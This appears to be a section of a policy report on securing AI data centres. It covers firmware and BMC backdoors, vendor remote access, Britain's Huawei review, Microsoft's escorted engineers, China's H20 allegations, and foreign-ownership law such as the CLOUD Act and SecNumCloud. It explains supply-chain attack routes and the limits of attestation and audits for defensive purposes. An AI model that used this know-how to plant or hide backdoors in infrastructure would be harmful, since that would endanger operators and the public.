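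A domestic reviewer is the best remedy for false passes. Under CMMC, the government can reassess a contractor when someone raises doubts about its certificate, and the government's result overrides the private assessor's. The country has 12 specialists and would need 32 to fully audit its 60 sites. If the tax office's reviewers took a quarter as long as a full audit at each site, the country would need eight specialists for the reviews.

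Random rechecks, like the auditor's own samples, are likely to miss rare problems. If the foreign firm invented the results for 20 of 60 servers, a reviewer who rechecks 10 at random has about a 99% chance of choosing at least one of the 20. If the firm invented the results for only one server, the chance of choosing it is 17%. The reviewer should therefore also repeat the tests whose results a foreign government would most want to falsify, such as those on the management network, in every review.

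Governments can also make risky testing more expensive instead of illegal. In April, the FCC asked for views on charging a fee, perhaps $20,000 per application, for devices tested in countries without an agreement, and using the money for extra checks after products go on sale. It has also created a faster queue for new types of device tested in the United States or in an agreement country. A fee would push companies to move their testing gradually, and it would have been worth trying before a complete ban. But it would be a poor defence against espionage, since a foreign intelligence service could easily pay it.

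In case the auditor leaves, the tax office needs a second firm that has agreed to take over. It also needs a copy of the working papers as the audit proceeds, which should stay in the country under its control. The second firm could then finish the remaining tests and repeat a few of the old ones, instead of starting again while the site runs without a current audit.

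## Foreign equipment, software and maintenance staff

A foreign auditor might spend six weeks at Northfield's second site, but the companies that supply its servers, chillers and batteries could have access for ten years, because the operator needs them to update and repair what they sold. An auditor therefore has to check what each vendor can still do after delivery, as well as whether the equipment arrived in good order.

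### How a vendor keeps access

Firmware updates are the most common route. If the second site has 5,000 servers and each contains 20 parts with their own firmware, the operator has 100,000 copies to maintain. Never installing updates leaves known flaws unfixed, but installing every update immediately lets the vendor, or anyone who has broken into the vendor's systems, change every server in one night. Trying each update on a few servers first helps, but only against faults that appear quickly.

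The BMC is a more powerful route because it controls the whole server. Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses that researchers have found in BMCs, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and ways to move from the BMC into the server. Server makers often use BMC firmware written by another company. In June 2025, the US agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a login bypass flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to several server makers.

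Vendors also keep accounts for remote support, so an engineer in another country can diagnose a fault within hours. These accounts usually stay open between faults, so an attacker who steals a password could use one to enter the network. In 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

Power and cooling controllers often send data to their manufacturer, sometimes through a built-in mobile modem that doesn't appear on the operator's network diagram. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, describes an attack in October on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. The intruders raised the temperature, and the shops had to throw away stock.

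A data centre would have much less time to react. If its chillers stop, the time until the cooling water gets too warm is roughly:

t = m × c × ΔT / P

Here m is the mass of chilled water in reserve, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4,190 joules), ΔT is the temperature rise the servers can tolerate and P is the power they draw. In a hall that draws 10 megawatts, 200 tonnes of water that can warm by 10°C would absorb the heat for about 14 minutes. Servers normally shut down before they suffer damage, but the training run would stop.

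WilmerHale advises developers to trace where a vendor designs, makes, programs, updates and services critical equipment, and to identify which systems can communicate externally, through which channels and with whom. An auditor can test the answers about communication, for example by disconnecting a chiller's controller from the network and using a radio receiver to check whether it is still transmitting.

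### Why an operating-system check can miss a change in firmware

When a server starts, its firmware runs first, prepares the memory and other devices, and then loads the operating system. If an administrator checks a device's firmware version, the operating system requests it from the device and the firmware itself supplies the answer, so altered firmware can return the genuine copy's version number. Antivirus software is similarly limited because it examines only files and memory that the operating system can reach. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is even further from the operating system's reach because it runs on a separate processor.

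Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that checks other software before it runs. In a common design, each piece of start-up code calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. A security chip then adds that hash to a running record:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(code))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Until the server restarts, software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so altered firmware cannot erase its own hash once the chip has recorded it. In attestation, the chip usually signs the final value, and a separate computer compares it with the value that genuine code would produce.

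### Six checks and their gaps

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Banned or outdated parts; the same firmware in several brands | Parts inside other parts; anything a supplier does not declare |
| Signed firmware | An update from someone without the vendor's signing key | Harmful code that the vendor signed |
| Attestation | Firmware that differs from the expected version | Flaws in the expected version; devices outside the measurement; changes in memory after start-up |
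| Physical inspection | Extra circuit boards, radios and broken seals | Changes inside a chip |
| Source-code review | Careless programming and hidden accounts | Differences between the code on paper and the code in the device |
| Supplier visit | Who can change and sign the code, and from where | Habits that staff drop while the visitors are there |

The inventory comes first, because an auditor cannot check a part without knowing that it exists. It can also show foreign parts that a brand name does not, since an American switch can contain Chinese transceivers and Taiwanese chips. The auditor should open a few machines and compare their parts with the inventory.

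A valid signature shows who signed the firmware but not whether the code is safe. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had planted malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. SolarWinds signed the updates without noticing the code, and about 18,000 customers received them.

Attestation has a similar weakness when the expected value comes from the vendor. If the vendor altered the firmware before publishing that value, the altered firmware will pass the check. Customers can reduce this risk by comparing values with one another. A vendor that gave special firmware to one ministry would then have to explain why no other customer had the same value. Comparing values would not reveal a back door in every copy.

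Physical inspection is most useful against tampering in transit. A document leaked in 2014 showed NSA staff opening intercepted Cisco equipment to add hidden devices before delivery. An inspector who compared a delivered machine with a trusted sample might notice an extra part, but not a change among the billions of transistors in a processor. Inspectors also risk believing unproven claims of tampering. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

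At 150 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 37 years to read the source code of a product with ten million lines. AI models have made this much faster, but the reviewer still has to prove that the device runs the same code. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Part of the code that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository, so someone who read only the repository could easily have missed it. The best remedy is to build the software from source and check that the result is identical to what the vendor ships.

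On a supplier visit, an auditor will learn less from a factory tour than from picking a past update at random and asking who wrote it, who reviewed it and who had access to the signing key. The SL5 draft includes most of these checks in its supply-chain controls, but no private customer has tried them together on one foreign vendor for as long as Britain did.

### Britain's examination of Huawei

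The British telecoms company BT began buying network equipment from Huawei in 2005, five years before Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. The centre's British staff could read Huawei's source code as well as test its products. In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government set up the oversight board the next year, and outside auditors began checking the centre's independence annually.

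The board explained in 2018 that its assurance was limited partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code in British networks. This was because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not reliably produce the same result. Some products also relied on an old operating system from another company that would soon stop supporting it.

The board's 2019 report found no material progress. In one base station product, the centre counted 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would mean finding and replacing every affected copy. The 2020 report described flaws in a broadband product that were serious enough for British operators to take extraordinary measures, although there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

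The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Its view is informative but not conclusive, because a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one. A state also has less need to plant flaws in a product that already has many.

In January 2020, the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer manage the risk. In July, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. It estimated that its decisions that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

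The centre was therefore good at finding poor engineering, but it could not make Huawei fix the problems quickly. After ten years it still could not rule out a back door. Britain has no similar public reports on Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's European rivals, so the centre's results do not show how much worse Huawei was. The immediate reason for the ban was a change in Huawei's suppliers, not the discovery of spying.

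### Microsoft's engineers in China

The centre in Banbury examined products, whereas the problem with Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department was that some of the American company's maintenance staff were in China.

The US Department of Defense requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Many of Microsoft's skilled engineers were neither, so the company used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. An engineer in China would explain what needed fixing and supply the commands, and the escort would enter them into the department's cloud system. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. It found that many escorts were former military personnel whom staffing firms had chosen for their clearances, and that they often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing.

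Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement and the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts could be contractors. The department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

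The audits did not reveal the facts either. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the firm that also assessed GCC High, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company had documented its controls accurately. It did not say whether Microsoft had done so, or whether its own assessors knew that unscreened staff could be abroad.

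Microsoft defended the sessions as "tightly monitored" and said it had other layers of protection. That may be true, and the omission from the plan is not evidence that any engineer abused the access. But an auditor who checked only that an escort attended every session would have passed a control that might not have worked. In a better test, an engineer would send a harmless command outside the agreed work to see whether the escort refused to enter it.

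Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud systems in July 2025. At first, the Pentagon said it might still let escorted foreign engineers view its infrastructure without operating it, depending on their country. In September, it barred cloud vendors from using staff in adversary countries and required more detailed maintenance records. Congress enacted a similar ban that December. These rules remove the engineers whom the Chinese government could most easily pressure. They do less about the risk that an escort will not understand the commands of an engineer in another country or of a dishonest engineer in the United States.

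### China's questions about the H20

Two weeks after the story about Microsoft's escorts, China made a similar complaint about an American product. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator said the chip contained technology for tracking it and shutting it down remotely.

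The CAC's grounds were that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature, according to an English version of its statement published by TRT World. The CAC did not publish a test of an H20 or a copy of suspicious firmware. A proposal to require tracking in future chips is weak evidence that existing chips have it.

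Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. In a later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also opposed adding such features, arguing that a single hidden control in every chip is a weakness that hackers could find too. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to deny the allegation, and outsiders cannot read all of its firmware to check.

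China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and it might also have issued the summons because a security warning could discourage H20 orders without a formal ban. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks before the summons. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

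An auditor could investigate the alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions separately. Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is, without a hidden radio. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Both this method and a remote shutdown command require a connection to the outside. The auditor could run a group of H20s on an isolated network, which would block both functions, and record any attempt by the chips or their software to contact another machine. This test would not rule out a hidden timer, or a function that becomes active only after a later firmware update.

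### Limits on each other's equipment

The United States relies mainly on the FCC to keep Chinese equipment out. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can be imported or sold. New models cannot get it if they are on the FCC's Covered List, a register of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the list used to name specific companies but now also covers categories of foreign-made products. Models that already had approval can generally stay on sale, but any new variant needs fresh approval. This avoids a sudden shortage for customers, but it can keep an old design on the market while blocking an improved version.

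The FCC extended the limits several times in 2026. In June, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reported an import ban on older Huawei and ZTE equipment. CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported a July vote to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed companies, regardless of brand. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) called this protectionist and quoted experts who said that politics mattered more than evidence.

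Later that month, the FCC added foreign-made grid inverters, which convert direct current from batteries and solar panels into alternating current, to its Covered List (Constantin, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, 2026). Within about four weeks it had narrowed the restriction (Casper, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, 2026). A data centre developer that had redesigned its battery system in early August might have done so unnecessarily.

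The hardest case for AI data centres is the optical transceiver, a small plug that turns electrical signals into light and back. A large cluster needs tens of thousands of them. The FCC left transceivers out of a rule it completed in September, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026). But in November, AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reported that officials still planned to ban new Chinese transceiver models, though they could drop the plan.

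Supporters of the ban fear that China could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Disruption seems the most realistic danger. A transceiver carries all the traffic on its link, but it has no outside connection of its own, so a thief would probably need a second compromised device to get the data out. Encrypting the traffic before it reaches the transceiver would also protect the data, but it would not prevent disruption.

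Chinese companies have about two-thirds of the world market for transceivers. If all their customers left, the remaining makers would have to triple their output. A ban on new models in one country would require a smaller increase, but American technology companies, which have an interest in giving a long estimate, told the White House that they could need up to a decade to comply. They also warned that China might stop exporting indium phosphide, which American makers need to make their own transceivers. According to AsiaOne, the plan for a ban gained momentum partly from a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, which has no bearing on whether transceivers are safe.

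China also restricts foreign equipment. In 2023, the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, and in late 2025 officials told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% domestic technology.

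Meanwhile, the United States is restricting the chips that China still wants to use. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in November that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion after new American rules on chips and overseas data centres. The rules require data centre companies outside China to get permission before renting a Chinese customer more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

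### Whether domestic vendors are safer

A country of ten million cannot build its own accelerators, so the tax office at Northfield's second site can only choose which foreign countries to depend on. The United States and China have a wider choice, and buying from a domestic vendor removes the serious risk that a hostile government will give the vendor a secret order. Inspectors may never find a well-hidden back door, so this risk is a good reason to exclude a likely attacker's companies from the most sensitive equipment.

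Domestic vendors still make mistakes, and foreign spies can break into them. SolarWinds, AMI and Microsoft are all American. Chinese hackers entered Microsoft's email service in 2023, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board found the next year that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. These cases show that a hostile state can exploit a vendor's products without owning or commanding the vendor. They are not evidence that American products are worse than Chinese ones, because American products are widely used and American investigators publish more about their failures.

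Dependence on one supplier can be harmful without any attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Because China depends on Nvidia, the United States could also slow Chinese AI development through its licensing rules, without a kill switch in any chip. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese AI companies get about 24% of their computing power from rented chips abroad and another 22% from smuggled ones. The AI developer Moonshot expects the time between its main models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to overseas computing.

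A second supplier reduces this kind of risk but can increase the risk of theft. Suppose each of two vendors has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, and the two are independent. If either vendor's equipment can keep the site running alone, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if a thief can reach the model weights through either vendor's equipment, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5% to 9.75%. Putting the two vendors' equipment in series, as the SL5 draft does with its encryption devices, protects secrets better because a thief has to defeat both.

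The right choice of vendor depends on the equipment. A vendor controlled by a hostile state should not supply BMCs, encryption devices or anything else with control over the whole site, even if its engineering is excellent. For pumps and transceivers, which the operator can isolate and replace, a second supplier, some spares and no remote access may be enough. A domestic vendor with poor engineering should not get a contract for either kind of equipment just because it is domestic. Foreign ownership of the data centre is a separate issue, since the owners may be able to overrule the operator's choice of vendors.

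### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon designated an American vendor, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. An army that relies on a model needs to know that the model will work during an operation, even if the developer disapproves of that operation. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views, and denied in court filings that it could alter or switch off Claude once the military was running it.

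Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, accepting the government's argument about influence. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

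The government reasonably argues that a vendor's nationality does not settle whether a customer can rely on it. During training, a developer shapes how its model behaves, and a later version may refuse work that an earlier one did. But this is true of every AI developer, so it does not explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than a competitor with the same technical powers. Anthropic differed in this dispute by having stated its limits openly. If that leads to a designation, other vendors have a reason not to disclose their own limits, and the customer may learn of them at a worse time.

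A government can also reduce a vendor's influence without excluding the company. It can keep a copy of the model on its own servers, test each new version before using it, and keep the old version and a competitor's model ready. These steps would work just as well with a foreign vendor, but they cannot make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The Pentagon would have to address those refusals in the contract or buy a different model.

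## Foreign ownership and the reach of foreign law

Northfield's second site could pass every check on its chips, software and staff but still be exposed through its owner. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to produce a customer's data or to stop serving that customer, and the company may have to obey even if the servers are abroad. American officials use the term foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for a foreign interest's power to direct or affect a company's decisions.

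The effect of an order under foreign law depends on what the company receiving it controls. A cloud company that runs the servers can usually copy files from them. A landlord who supplies only walls, power and cooling normally cannot read a tenant's files, but can cut off the power. An AI developer that keeps its model weights on rented servers therefore needs to know who owns both the cloud company and the landlord.

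### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013, a US judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, providers of communications and remote computing services must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

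American investigators must still use the kinds of legal order that existed before the Act. To get the contents of messages and files, they need in practice a judge's warrant based on probable cause of a crime. A court order or subpoena may be enough for records such as names and login times. The Act also gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but does not appear to have concluded it. A provider with an EU customer can still argue that the court should respect European law, under which a foreign court order alone does not justify transferring personal data. If the court rejects that argument,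 the provider would have to break one law or the other.

Lawyers disagree about what "control" means. On a narrow reading, an American parent does not control files that a European subsidiary manages with its own staff and encrypts with its own keys. On a broader reading, the parent controls any files it has the legal right or practical ability to demand. It is safer for a customer to assume the broader reading, because American courts have often ordered parent companies to produce a subsidiary's documents.

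The US Justice Department has said that the Act can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. A French company with an American branch may therefore be subject to it.

Intelligence agencies have used a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. As Congress renewed it in 2024, Section 702 let them compel providers to help monitor foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The renewal also widened the definition of a provider to cover many companies with access to equipment that stores or carries communications, which could include data centre operators. People who consider only the CLOUD Act can therefore underestimate the reach of American law.

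### Two readings of China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law contains the duty that worries the FCC. It requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

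Huawei relied on the milder reading when it argued against American restrictions. Its Chinese lawyers said the law did not authorise the state to make companies install back doors and did not bind subsidiaries outside China. Chinese officials have also said they do not ask companies to spy abroad.

Critics reply that the duty in Article 7 has no geographical limit and that Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad. Even if an Australian subsidiary is not a Chinese "organisation", its parent in Shanghai is one, and the parent can instruct the subsidiary. A company that objected would have no independent court to turn to, and the duty of secrecy would discourage it from telling its customers.

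The critics have the better argument about risk, although neither side can cite a published judgment that settles the law's meaning. The CLOUD Act specifies what investigators can demand and lets a provider challenge those demands before a judge, while China's law does neither. Section 702 orders are also secret, which narrows the contrast, but American companies have sometimes fought surveillance orders in court and published the results.

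### France's ownership ceilings

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. According to *Inside SecNumCloud 3.2*, by the French cloud company Scalingo, the current version of the scheme was the first to exclude providers based outside Europe or with majority non-European ownership.

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires a provider to have its head office and main establishment in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Shareholders from outside the EU may not have a veto or appoint most of the board, however small their stake.

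The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, along with technical data such as logs and administrators' identities, and must administer the service from there. Support staff outside the EU may help customers, but the provider must list what they can do and supervise their access from inside the EU.

ANSSI allows a qualified provider to use suppliers from outside the EU, including American ones, on two conditions. The supplier must have no technical means of obtaining the customers' data. The provider must also be able to keep the service running without that supplier, either with its own skills or through at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified. If a provider changes in a way that could affect whether it meets these conditions, it has a month to tell its customers.

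These conditions apply in addition to ordinary security tests. The provider must commission an annual audit from a firm the agency has qualified. The audit examines a sample of every type of server and includes penetration tests of exposed administration pages and a review of security code the provider wrote itself.

SecNumCloud is voluntary for most private companies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that French state bodies need it in practice when they put particularly sensitive data in a cloud. According to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the French certification firm LSTI, a decree of 14 April 2026 made this requirement legally binding for certain data.

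### Google's software under a French owner

S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence company Thales, which holds the majority. It sells cloud services that run on Google's software in data centres near Paris. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) qualified the service for three years from 17 December 2025 and states that the service protects customers from non-European law.

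Thales's *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes a Google Cloud region that Thales runs autonomously, with strict separation between systems. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* adds that the service has no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud. New Google features arrive after a short delay, during which S3NS confirms that they meet the certification's requirements. An unsigned catalogue entry, Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, reports that every update passes through a staging process that Thales controls.

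| Risk | What the structure does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A US court orders Google to produce a customer's files | Google should have no technical means of getting them | A flaw or hidden function in Google's software |
| A US court sends the order to Thales or S3NS | A French owner and head office give the court a weaker claim | Thales does business in the United States, so a court might still assert jurisdiction |
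| Google switches the service off remotely | S3NS staff run it on isolated machines | Little, if the isolation works |
| Washington forbids Google to supply updates | S3NS can keep running the version it has | Unfixed flaws accumulate and new features stop |
| Google, or someone who has hacked it, sends a harmful update | Thales checks updates before installing them | A well-hidden change could pass the checks |

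The fourth risk is the most serious in a long dispute. Abilian, a French open-source software company, says in a scorecard that S3NS could run for a time on a licensed copy of the software while looking for an alternative, but that its dependence on Google's technology limits its autonomy. Abilian has an interest in criticising closed American software, but the point is hard to dispute. Suppose researchers find 40 serious flaws a month in the software and attackers learn to use one in 50. After six months without updates, S3NS would have 240 unfixed flaws, and attackers would probably be using about five of them. Its engineers could repair some if they had the source code and understood it well enough.

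The dependence may grow as S3NS adds AI. Futurum's *S3NS & Sovereignty* reports that S3NS plans to offer foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. A customer can move ordinary files to another cloud within weeks, but rebuilding an application around a different model would take much longer.

A wholly French cloud company would avoid the dependence on Google's cloud software, but it would still need American accelerators and their firmware.

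### The European cloud certification dispute

France wanted similar rules for the whole EU. In 2020, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of a European certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). Later drafts required providers seeking the highest level of certification to have their headquarters in the EU and to be free from foreign control.

France, Italy and Spain supported the ownership requirements. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the countries that objected, mainly because they feared losing access to the best services and provoking a trade dispute with the United States. In 2024, 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, asked governments to keep the requirements. American cloud companies opposed them, as did several European financial associations whose members buy American services.

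A draft from March 2024 dropped the ownership rules and required providers only to disclose where they store data and which countries' laws apply to them. This satisfied neither side, and the scheme stalled. The disclosure would have helped a small country that lacks the staff to investigate a provider's owners, but it would not have stopped a country whose laws apply to the provider from giving it an order.

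On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, partly to restart such schemes. The trade publication TechInformed reported that the proposal would require ENISA to prepare a draft scheme within a year of a Commission request, and that the Commission expected work on the EUCS to resume. As of early December, no final EUCS appears to exist.

The proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would deal with foreign influence separately from certification. The law firm CMS explains that its supply-chain rules address "non-technical" risks, which come from dependence on a supplier or influence over it rather than from flaws in its code or hardware. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that this would be the EU's first such framework across all the industries covered by the NIS2 directive. Gleiss Lutz's *European Commission publishes proposal for Cybersecurity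 Act revision* adds that the EU could exclude high-risk suppliers from critical areas and fine companies that break the rules up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

Assessing technical security and ownership separately is sensible. A service can have excellent encryption and an owner that a hostile government controls, and a single grade for both would hide one of these facts. But the separation also moves the argument about American companies into another law.

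### The four levels in the Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of 3 June 2026 would require a public body to assess how much harm foreign control could do before it buys a cloud service, and then to choose a service at one of four levels. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that member states would keep responsibility for the assessment, with guidance from the Commission.

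The annex to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains the criteria. The shares of public-sector work in this table are the Commission's working assumptions, as reported in a law firm's analysis on the legal site Mondaq, except for the Level 3 share, which is 100% minus the other three.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main conditions | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
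| 1 | Anyone, unless the controlling country makes companies report unexploited software flaws to its authorities | Provider, equipment and data in the EU; support may come from abroad, with safeguards | About 70% |
| 2 | As for Level 1, if the provider blocks foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Staff and support in the EU; a full list of software components; source-code audits of foreign security software | About 20% |
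| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country that the Commission has recognised | Staff are EU citizens | About 9% |
| 4 | EU owners only | No foreign company controls the design or maintenance of the software | About 1% |

Without naming China, the condition on software flaws would probably exclude Chinese providers from every level, because Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days. American companies could still compete at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2 they would have to prevent access by the US government, and it is unclear how they could promise this while the CLOUD Act applies to them.

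For Level 3, the Commission could recognise a country if it protects personal data adequately, keeps its cloud market open to EU companies and cannot force a provider to disrupt a service. According to Mondaq, an American company could not qualify alone but might through a venture like S3NS. Inside Global Tech (2026), another legal blog, explains that Level 4 removes this exception and requires the provider to control all its software components. S3NS would very probably fail Level 4 because Google designs the software.

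The criteria leave a large gap for AI because the annex excludes hardware from their scope. A provider could reach Level 4 with a data centre full of American accelerators that it could not replace or repair without American help. From Level 2 upwards, however, the European Commission would forbid anyone to train an AI system operated by a foreign country or company on data the service generates.

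Reactions follow commercial interests fairly closely. The European Parliamentary Research Service's November briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), found support among several European groups, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, called the proposal discriminatory. Others think it is too weak. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, expects it to preserve the status quo, partly because the higher levels depend on whether an activity helps to preserve "public order". The assumption that 70% of work would stay at Level 1 supports this criticism. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil groups, warned that the wider plan could deepen dependence on foreign companies unless public money and purchasing favour European ones.

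The Act's public purchasing rules would give only a little weight to research and manufacturing in the EU, for which a bidder could earn up to 15 of 120 points, or 12.5%.

The Act was still a proposal in December 2026. In Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of the European Parliament said it should give Europe greater control over essential technologies. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) reports that the two members in charge of the Act have drafted amendments that would close loopholes, strengthen the audits and bring some private companies' obligations closer to those of public bodies. Cattan, who supports these changes, says member states have been working on two sets of unpublished amendments of their own. Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of many American technology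 companies, is chairing those talks. The Act is unlikely to be adopted before 2027.

### A Chinese landlord in Sydney

The European proposals concern cloud companies, but in Sydney the worry was who owned a data centre building. Australia's Defence Department rented space there for some of its servers from Global Switch, a British company. In December 2016, a Chinese consortium bought 49% of Global Switch for £2.4 billion. Chinese investors later took control, so the department's landlord became Chinese-controlled without the department signing anything.

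A foreign-owned landlord could harm a data centre tenant without access to its files. It runs the doors, cameras, power and cooling, so it could see who visits, let someone into the cable ducts or shut the servers down in a crisis. Encryption would protect the files on the disks, but it would not stop the landlord from cutting off the cooling.

In 2017, the department said it would move its data out by 2020. It later extended its contract to 2025, reportedly after moving its most sensitive files. No public evidence shows that anyone used the site to spy on the department. The case is better evidence of how long a government can take to leave a building than of what a Chinese owner would do with it. In late 2024, the Australian investment company HMC Capital agreed to buy Global Switch's Australian business for about A$1.9 billion. This returned the building to Australian ownership, in another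 deal that the department did not control.

Australia introduced its Hosting Certification Framework in 2021 to deal with this kind of problem. It has two levels of certification, and government agencies must use a certified provider for data classified as PROTECTED. At the Assured level, the provider accepts financial penalties or similar terms that protect the government against the cost of moving to another provider if ownership changes. At the Strategic level, the government can also set conditions on who owns and controls the provider.

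Unlike SecNumCloud, the framework does not cap foreign shareholdings, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, both American, have held Strategic certification. Having no cap gives agencies more choice, and a contract can cover a future sale that an audit would miss. But a contract does not override the CLOUD Act, and a penalty is useful only if it covers the full cost of moving. For an AI data centre, that could include losses from months of waiting for other accelerators.

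### Reviewing the buyer before the sale

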